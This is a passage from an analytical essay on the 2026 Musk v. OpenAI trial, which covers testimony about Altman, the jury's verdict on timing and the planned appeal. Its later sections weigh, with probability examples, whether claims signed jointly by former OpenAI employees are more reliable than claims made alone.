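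McCauley gave the jury a similar account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, but her account is probably not independent of Murati's. She testified that Sutskever had sent her dozens of pages of examples of Altman's conduct, and his material came largely from Murati. Murati's complaint was about what Altman had said, so her testimony does not establish that OpenAI released the model without a review.

### GPT-4, Microsoft and India

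In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo alleged that GPT-4 had been poorly tested before its release in Microsoft's Bing. That release was probably the same event as the India test that, according to Keach Hagey, Altman had not told the directors about.

Musk's side had hired David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, as an expert on nonprofits. At trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 before it went through OpenAI's safety review. Schizer replied that it would be a big problem if a chief executive withheld such information from the board.

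Schizer did not know whether any of this had happened. His role was to assume that Molo's facts were true and comment on what they would mean, so his answer is not evidence that the test took place. The directors could give better evidence because they knew what Altman had and had not told them.

Press coverage confused the matter further. SarkariForms reports that McCauley said Altman had misdescribed the legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo before "its launch in India". Hagey had reported the India test and the misrepresented approvals as two separate complaints, and The Mendocino Voice does not mention India in connection with GPT-4 Turbo. Business Insider most likely merged the two episodes, in which case its article does not support the India story.

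Neither episode shows that a model was dangerous. Schizer answered that objection by saying that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. That is the right standard for a safety procedure, because its purpose is to find out whether a model is safe before anyone uses it. But the episodes are evidence of how OpenAI was run, and little evidence of how much risk the public faced.

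### OpenAI's witnesses

Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". On cross-examination, Molo confronted him with testimony from seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy, according to DW. Molo was in effect making a collective claim, and it was better than most because the seven had testified under oath. But they included Murati, Sutskever and Toner, who had been in contact about Altman before his dismissal, so the seven accounts were not all independent.

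On 13 May, the last day of testimony, Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, gave the most favourable account of the company's culture. He joined as an intern in 2017, so he had seen more of its history than Campbell. He said OpenAI was deeply committed to safety and to its mission, and he praised Altman's and Brockman's leadership.

Achiam's best-known story was about a staff meeting in February 2018, where Musk announced that he was leaving the board because Tesla would be competing with OpenAI for engineers. Achiam told him that racing to build AGI would be unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues including Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". OpenAI's lawyers showed the trophy in court, but the judge did not admit it as evidence.

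Local News Matters reported that about 50 or 60 people had attended, nearly the whole staff, so many people could have contradicted Achiam if he had made the exchange up. The exchange suggests that OpenAI's staff valued safety in 2018 and that Musk reacted badly to a challenge. It does not rebut Campbell's description of how the company changed after 2021.

Achiam's general praise, like Jan Leike's general criticism in 2024, is harder to check because it sums up the attitude of a large organisation. One of Musk's lawyers, Alexandra Eynon, got Achiam to confirm that his equity in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. His testimony therefore favoured his own interests, whereas Markov and Kokotajlo had probably acted against theirs by criticising OpenAI. That is a reason to give his opinion of the company less weight, but not to ignore it. People who stay at a company may hold equity in it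 and also sincerely believe in it, and a trial about OpenAI's culture would have been lopsided if only people who left had testified.

OpenAI also called three experts to answer Schizer, who had testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 recapitalisation without properly assessing what it received in return. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, objected that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced Musk's donations and found that OpenAI had spent all of them on its mission.

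Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, looked at the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. He added that most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own, and that a subsidiary could be larger than its parent. His examples included the trust that owns Hershey, which the April letter also cited.

Hemel's evidence conflicts with the letter less than it first appears to. The signatories wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of a large business, and they did not object to a charity owning one. Hemel was also describing the structure after OpenAI had dropped its December 2024 plan and accepted the attorneys general's terms, so the critics had asked for part of the control he found so unusual.

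Both sides told the jury that the case depended on who was telling the truth. In closing, Molo argued that the defendants could not win if the jurors did not trust Altman. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that every other important witness and all the documents backed Altman's account and that nothing backed Musk's, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Eddy's claim ignores Murati and the former directors if it is applied to the whole trial. It is more defensible if limited to the dispute over what conditions Musk had attached to his donations, because they said little about that.

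### A verdict about dates

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so it did not have to decide whom to trust. Its nine members began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and reached their unanimous verdict before 10:30.

OpenAI argued that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim, because any harm he complained of had happened before a cut-off date that differed from count to count. The American Bazaar gave the dates as 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, described a single three-year limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so that limit fits the first count, but the date for the second is only two years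 before the suit.

The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge, but she had said beforehand that she would very likely follow it. In remarks that Gold and Delouya quoted, she adopted the jury's findings as the court's own. She thought a substantial amount of evidence supported the findings and said she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot".

On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). After three weeks of testimony, they made no finding on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Altman had misled his colleagues. The judge had called the charitable trust question a "toss-up" in March 2025.

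The jury found only that Musk's claims were filed too late. It did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity or what Musk's motives were for suing. Both sides read more into the result. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that the only question was when. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

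The verdict matters even less for the former employees' own claims, which objected to a plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, four months after Musk sued. A finding that Musk waited too long to complain about earlier events does not bear on whether that plan would have violated the charitable purpose. OpenAI had also abandoned the plan a year before the trial, so no court was likely to rule on it.

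### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because letting the result stand would create "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The Decoder's article reports only that he had announced an appeal, although its headline describes him as already appealing.

Musk's prospects on appeal looked poor. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline passed was a question of fact, and appeals courts usually defer to trial courts on facts. The advisory jury complicates this a little. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, although they can make an outcome seem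 more legitimate. The appeal would therefore depend on the judge's own findings, which matched the jury's.

*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that on 26 May Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. It is unclear whether they have since filed the appeal. If it succeeded, the trial court would probably have to decide the questions the jury never reached, and the evidence of Campbell, Murati and Achiam could then affect the outcome.

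## Whether pooled claims are more reliable than individual ones

The 2026 trial ended without a finding on most of what former OpenAI employees had said, so readers still have to judge those claims by who made them and what evidence they had. More signatures can make a claim more reliable, since twelve people are less likely than one to misremember the same conversation. But an extra signature helps only if the signer knew something the others did not, or would have refused to sign a false statement.

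### Six cases compared

| Case | People | First-hand knowledge | Documents | Penalty for a false statement | OpenAI's chance to reply | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure statements of 2024 | One at a time | Strong on the speaker's own work, short on detail | Almost none | A possible lawsuit | In the press | Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth; Leike joined Anthropic |
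| Amicus brief, April 2025 | 12 | Memories of a meeting and of recruiting | The Charter and Altman's Senate testimony | No oath, but a court can punish a lawyer for baseless filings | In the press; the judge refused the brief before OpenAI had to answer it | Some worked at Anthropic, according to OpenAI |
| Markov's declaration | 1 | Altman's denial at a staff meeting | Leaked exit papers | Prosecution for perjury | In the press, without cross-examination | OpenAI equity on one side, a job at Anthropic on the other |
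| Open letter, April 2025 | 10 former employees among 35 people | Almost none used | A source for nearly every claim | Loss of reputation, or a defamation suit | In the press and in talks with the attorneys general | None of the ten worked at Anthropic |
| The OpenAI Files | Two watchdog groups, no staff signatures | Only in quotations | More than 200 sources | Loss of reputation, or a defamation suit | OpenAI declined to comment | Campaigners who denied taking competitors' money |
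| Campbell's testimony, 2026 | 1 | Strong on her team and its closure | None in press accounts | Prosecution for perjury | Cross-examination | Witness for Musk's side, but critical of xAI |

Each of the two sworn statements in the table came from a single person. The twelve former employees could each have sworn a declaration about what they remembered, but Sharon Goldman's Fortune report on the filing mentioned only Markov's. The joint documents were better supported by published sources, while the individual witnesses faced stronger penalties for false statements, and Campbell also faced questioning.

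Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees risked the same loss for true criticism as for false criticism. This made criticism rarer without making it more accurate, whereas the risk of prosecution for perjury gives witnesses a reason to be accurate.

### When agreement counts as evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. He gave two examples in which more people agreeing adds no evidence. A guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers is no better evidence than the guru's word alone. Hearing the same rumour from four people is likewise no better than hearing it from one, if none of the four had access to the facts.

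He proved the point with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that two people, X and Y, both believe a claim. The ratio for the two of them together is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by this fraction:

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y copies everything X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the fraction is 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if she copies X only 80% of the time, as long as she is as likely to copy him when he is wrong as when he is right. Alvin Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

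A second person's agreement with a claim adds evidence if she would sometimes have caught the first person's mistake. She might have her own access to the facts, like a second eyewitness, or she might look for flaws in the first person's reasons and find none. A former employee who checks the footnotes in a draft letter and would refuse to sign if they were wrong adds some evidence, even if she has no inside knowledge. One who signs because she trusts her friends adds much less.

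Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people could treat witnesses as independent until they had a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often get their views from the same person. The same caution is sensible with former colleagues at one company.

*When experts disagree* (2006) rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule, on the grounds that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. A follower seems to add something in at least one kind of case. A former employee may know nothing about a claim but know from experience that the people who drafted it are careful, and she might have refused to sign for careless ones. Her signature is then evidence that the drafters are careful, and so indirect evidence for the claim. This would matter most for private recollections, which readers cannot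 check.

Witnesses can also fail to be independent without copying anyone. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder case with three witnesses. One reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but they are weak evidence if the witnesses have talked to each other, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them reported guesses as facts. Bovens and Hartmann define independent witnesses as those who report only what they have observed themselves.

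Agreement among independent witnesses supports a claim only if the witnesses know something about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out a proof that if two independent reports each leave the probability of a claim unchanged, so do the two together. If each report raises the probability a little, the two together raise it more than either does alone. So a few people with even slightly reliable knowledge of OpenAI's safety tests could establish something about them by agreeing, but a hundred people with no such knowledge could not.

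The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why agreement between unreliable witnesses can be strong evidence. A false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several false witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same one by chance. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) similarly argues that the proof about worthless reports does not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. If several former employees had separately described the same slide or awkward question at the late 2020 staff meeting, their agreement would be hard to explain unless they had been there or had discussed their accounts.

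### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a former employee has a 60% chance of asserting a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and otherwise says nothing. Her assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a reader who starts at even odds should be 75% confident that the claim is true after hearing it from her.

Bovens and Hartmann use the same two probabilities to describe a witness. When *n* independent witnesses all report the same thing, their formula reduces to:

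confidence = *a* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)*x*ⁿ)

Here *a* is the reader's confidence before anyone speaks, and *x* is the probability of a false report divided by the probability of a true one. In this example, *x* is one third. With twelve witnesses, the combined likelihood ratio is 3¹², or 531,441, so the reader should be more than 99.999% confident.

Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that all twelve are repeating one source. The reader has to add up the two ways in which twelve people could have come to make the same claim:

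| How all twelve came to assert it | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.9 × 0.6¹² ≈ 0.002 | 0.9 × 0.2¹² ≈ 0.000000004 |
| By repeating one source | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Total | About 0.062 | About 0.02 |

The likelihood ratio falls from 531,441 to about 3.1, and the reader's confidence falls to about 76%, one percentage point higher than it would be without the eleven extra witnesses.

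The reader's confidence falls so steeply because twelve independent witnesses would rarely all speak up. Even if the claim is true, they would all do so only about 0.2% of the time, whereas one source with eleven followers would produce the same result 60% of the time. So when all twelve agree, the reader should raise her estimate that they share a source from 10% to about 98%. Even if she initially sees only a 1% chance of a common source, her confidence in the claim falls almost as far, to about 80%.

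Two witnesses who are certainly independent would leave her 90% confident. In this example, finding one more person who definitely had separate knowledge is therefore better than collecting ten more signatures from people who might not have.

The exact result depends on how willing people are to speak. If each of twelve witnesses would assert a true claim with a probability of 0.95 and a false one with a third of that probability, and there is a 10% chance that they share a common source, their combined likelihood ratio is about 18, which gives a confidence of 95%. With the same chance of a common source and a ratio of 3 for each witness, no number of signatures can raise the combined ratio above 30.

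The example also treats copying as all or nothing, but real colleagues share only some of their information. Nobody knows the right numbers for the 2025 documents, so readers cannot use the calculation to decide how confident to be. It still shows that the number of signatories matters much less than where each of them got the information.

### Which kinds of claim gain from pooling

MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) summarised the twelve former employees' brief as arguing that removing nonprofit control would contradict OpenAI's mission and Charter, and would breach the trust of people who had joined or supported OpenAI because of them. The first claim is mostly about documents and law. The second depends on what particular people heard and relied on, so having twelve signatories strengthens it more than the first.

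One person with a document can establish what it says. The claim that OpenAI's Charter promises to assist a competitor, for example, is no more reliable when twelve people make it. A group can still find documents that one person would miss and notice when a quotation leaves out its context. Confirmation from OpenAI is more valuable. In its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had chosen a nonprofit because they believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. OpenAI had no reason to invent a point that its critics were also making, so the letter supports their account of 2015 more than additional signatures would.

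Pooling helps most when people make first-hand claims based on separate observations. The recruiting claim in the brief probably qualifies. Different employees interviewed the twelve at different times, so if each of them remembers hearing about nonprofit control, that is close to twelve separate observations of how OpenAI recruited. The staff meeting in late 2020 was a single event, and only those who attended could remember it. At least three of the twelve, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI then, according to the dates in the open letter on the Not for Private Gain website. Steven Adler joined at some point that year. Campbell and Kokotajlo joined later, so their signatures show only that they trusted their colleagues' memories of the meeting.

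Some first-hand claims do not become more reliable when pooled. Only Campbell knows why she left, so her colleagues could confirm that OpenAI had closed her team but could not make her explanation more certain.

Inferences about motive usually gain the least from pooling. If twelve people read the same leaked exit papers and all conclude that Altman lied, their agreement adds little because they are relying on the same evidence. The eleven others who signed the brief did not sign Markov's declaration, so they did not join his charge that OpenAI had used its Charter as a facade. Claims about motive also tend to start from a lower probability. With the numbers in the example, two independent witnesses raise a claim from 50% to 90%, but from 10% only to 50%. A deception that lasted for years is less likely at the outset than a broken promise, so it needs more evidence.

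Separate incidents can make a claim about character more credible. If several executives each describe from memory a different occasion when Altman misreported what somebody had said, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation. A joint statement that he is dishonest, without those separate accounts, would not have the same effect.

Legal forecasts depend on expertise and reasoning, so a former AI researcher's signature adds little to a law professor's. Alvin Goldman suggested that laypeople who cannot follow an expert argument can still watch how the debate goes. If one side keeps answering the other's points and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first side knows more. The critics did well on this test in the spring of 2025, because OpenAI's spokespeople answered a point about control by promising that the nonprofit would survive. But a two-sentence press statement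 shows little of what a company's lawyers can argue. OpenAI's lawyers made a serious case about competition in their letter to Bonta, while conceding that the directors of a PBC have to balance the mission against profit.

Some forecasts become easy to check with time. Alvin Goldman's example is a solar eclipse, which only astronomers can predict but anyone can see when it happens. People who repeatedly make such predictions correctly earn some trust for their next one. The former employees and their co-signatories have no such record yet from this dispute, because the attorneys general changed the plan before anyone could see whether the main forecasts were right.

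### Seventeen people and 22 signatures

Twelve former employees signed the brief and 10 signed the April letter. Five signed both, as Sharon Goldman reported when the letter came out, so the 22 signatures came from 17 people. In the worked example, counting those five twice would overstate the likelihood ratio by a factor of 243, even if all 17 people were independent.

Pooling the claims did not make them more reliable. Most of the twelve who signed the brief had worked on safety or policy, so many of them knew each other, shared managers and lost the same arguments. Seven of the ten who signed the letter left OpenAI in 2024, when it closed two safety teams and the public learned about its exit agreements. People who go through the same bad experiences at a company can reach the same harsh view of it without copying each other.

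The two documents were also linked through Lawrence Lessig, who filed the brief and signed the letter. Some of the press reports cited in the letter drew on the same small group of critics, so its footnotes may lead back to its own signatories.

Shared interests cause a similar problem, because adding people with the same bias does not average it out. Alvin Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader could collect dozens of company-sponsored studies and still get too favourable a picture. Similarly, former safety staff may all overrate how much safety work OpenAI should have done, and people who still hold shares in the company may all underrate it.

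Self-selection matters even more. In practice, somebody looked for former employees who were willing to sign, whereas the worked example treats the twelve as people the reader picked in advance. Suppose an organiser approaches 100 former employees, each with the probabilities from the example. About 60 would sign a true claim and about 20 a false one, so she could almost certainly find twelve signatories in either case. A reader would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the claim is true from the fact that twelve people signed it.

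The number who declined would be much more informative, but the letter lists only the people who signed. If only 12 of 100 had agreed, and all 100 had felt free to speak, that would count strongly against the claim, because even a false claim should have attracted about 20. But former employees had many other reasons to decline. They owed OpenAI confidentiality, might still have owned its shares, and might not have wanted to help Musk by signing the brief. Seven of the twelve who signed the brief did not sign the letter published twelve days later. They may have disagreed with it or not been asked.

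The 17 did not all work at OpenAI at the same time. Page Hedley left in 2018, before OpenAI had a for-profit arm, and Nisan Stiennon left in 2020, while Anish Tondwalkar joined only in 2023. If Hedley and Tondwalkar had separately written down what OpenAI told them about its structure when they joined, their agreement would be good evidence that the message had stayed the same for years. The letter contains no such accounts.

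### The staff letter of November 2023

After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding his return. That letter had far more signatures than the brief and the open letter combined, so judging his fitness to run the company by signature counts would favor him.

Later accounts give reasons not to treat the November 2023 staff letter calling for Sam Altman's return as evidence that every signatory trusted him. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever both signed despite their complaints about Altman. Other signatories recalled fearing that OpenAI would collapse, and one mentioned a coming share sale in which employees had millions of dollars at stake.

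An employee could have had good reasons to sign whether or not Altman was honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee would sign with probability 0.95 if he was honest and 0.90 if he was not. One signature then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which is very weak evidence that he was honest. But if a reader treated 100 such signatures as independent and multiplied their ratios, the combined ratio would be more than 200 to 1 in favour of his honesty. That figure is far too high because the signatures were not independent. The same fears and the same share sale affected everybody in the same few days.

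Most of the signatories also had no way of knowing what Altman had told the directors, which was why the board had lost confidence in him. The few people who dealt with him directly were better placed to judge. Alvin Goldman made the same point about science, arguing that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists. A smaller group can carry more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. The directors and executives who complained about Altman were better informed than the staff as a whole, but several of them had been in contact with one another, so they were not very independent either.

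The 2023 letter is still excellent evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, or at least preferred that to the alternative, because each signatory was the best authority on his or her own preference. Joint statements are strongest when people speak for themselves in this way.

Critics who discount the November 2023 staff letter because of money and social pressure should judge the 2025 documents by the same standard. The 2025 signatories were under less of this pressure because they had already left OpenAI and were not in the middle of a crisis, and some stood to lose money if they succeeded. But many had friends among the other signatories, and several had already criticised OpenAI in public, which would have made it awkward to change their minds.

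### The case for signing together

A joint statement gives its signers some protection from retaliation, because a company can more easily sue, shun or discredit one critic than a dozen, particularly when the dozen include professors and Nobel laureates. Former employees who still held OpenAI units had particular reason to worry, because the company controlled their sale. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of state attorneys general asked the company to protect its employees from retaliation after an AI security breach. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed for a "breach of trust" wrote jointly in October 2026 that they feared the affair had chilled open disagreement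 about safety. According to the same story, OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out.

The protection of signing together makes a statement more likely to appear, but not necessarily more accurate. It can still improve the public record as a whole. If the only people willing to speak alone are those with nothing to lose or unusually strong feelings, a joint letter may bring in more moderate critics, whose views are closer to those of the typical former employee.

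Signing together can also improve accuracy directly, because each signer can object to a statement that contradicts their memory or that they cannot support. The filing of 11 April 2025 allows a rough comparison, since it included both the joint brief and Markov's declaration. The twelve argued in the brief that giving up nonprofit control would violate the mission, which stayed closer to the evidence than Markov's accusation in his declaration that Altman had lied.

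This does not prove that Markov's colleagues restrained him. Lessig may have kept the personal accusation separate because he wanted a sober legal brief, or the others may have agreed with Markov but feared a lawsuit. Still, a text that twelve people must approve will tend to lose its most doubtful claims, whatever their reasons for objecting.

The open letter shows some of the same caution. The signatories asked whether Altman would receive shares in the restructured company, but noted that press reports conflicted and that he had denied a rumour about a 7% stake. They marked two of the six safeguards "unknown" rather than guessing. But they also wrote that OpenAI "reneged" on its promise of computing power, although the promise had no clear schedule, so the 35 signatories did not catch everything. People who sign a long letter may read the supporting list less closely than the main argument.

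Unlike a signed statement, the OpenAI Files did not need the agreement of the former employees it quoted, so they had no chance to object to a heading or ask for missing context. The two groups that compiled it had to agree on the text, but both were campaigning against OpenAI. A compiled claim can therefore have far more sources than a signed one and still be corrected less.

### The case for speaking alone

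A person who speaks alone can give details that a group would leave out. Twelve people can all sign a sentence about how OpenAI described itself to recruits, but only one of them can say who interviewed her, what he said and which other offer she turned down. Outsiders need such details to check her story, and these incidental details also make agreement between witnesses convincing. Because the twelve merged their memories into one text, readers cannot tell whether they remembered the same things separately.

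Merging claims also hides who is responsible for each one. Readers of the brief cannot tell who attended the 2020 meeting, who heard about it later, and who trusted the others. If the account were wrong, each signatory could truthfully say that he had relied on someone else. Markov's declaration has weaknesses, but the memory and reasoning in it are clearly his, and he could have faced prosecution for a deliberate falsehood.

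Lawyers can also cross-examine a single witness, which they cannot do with a paragraph written by twelve people. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Campbell about computing power, her answers showed where she disagreed with the company more precisely than the brief she had signed a year earlier. The questioning also gave OpenAI a fair chance to weaken her evidence, which is part of the reason to give weight to the parts that held up.

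The 2024 statements show the disadvantages of speaking alone. Confidentiality kept much of the useful detail out of them, and the speakers had no colleague to challenge sweeping phrases before they became headlines. Leike's remark about "shiny products" reached far more people than his narrower complaint about computing power, which others could have checked and some later supported.

Instead of signing one merged text, each of the twelve former employees could have written a short sworn account without consulting the others, stating when they had worked at OpenAI, what they had heard themselves, and what they had learned from someone else. Lessig could then have filed the accounts together. Filing as a group would still have given them some protection from retaliation, and readers could have seen how many people remembered the 2020 meeting and whether their memories matched. Judge Gonzalez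 Rogers would probably still have refused to consider the accounts at that stage, because she was deciding questions of law. They would have been more useful to the attorneys general, who could have interviewed each person and asked OpenAI for the recording, slides or emails that would settle the matter.
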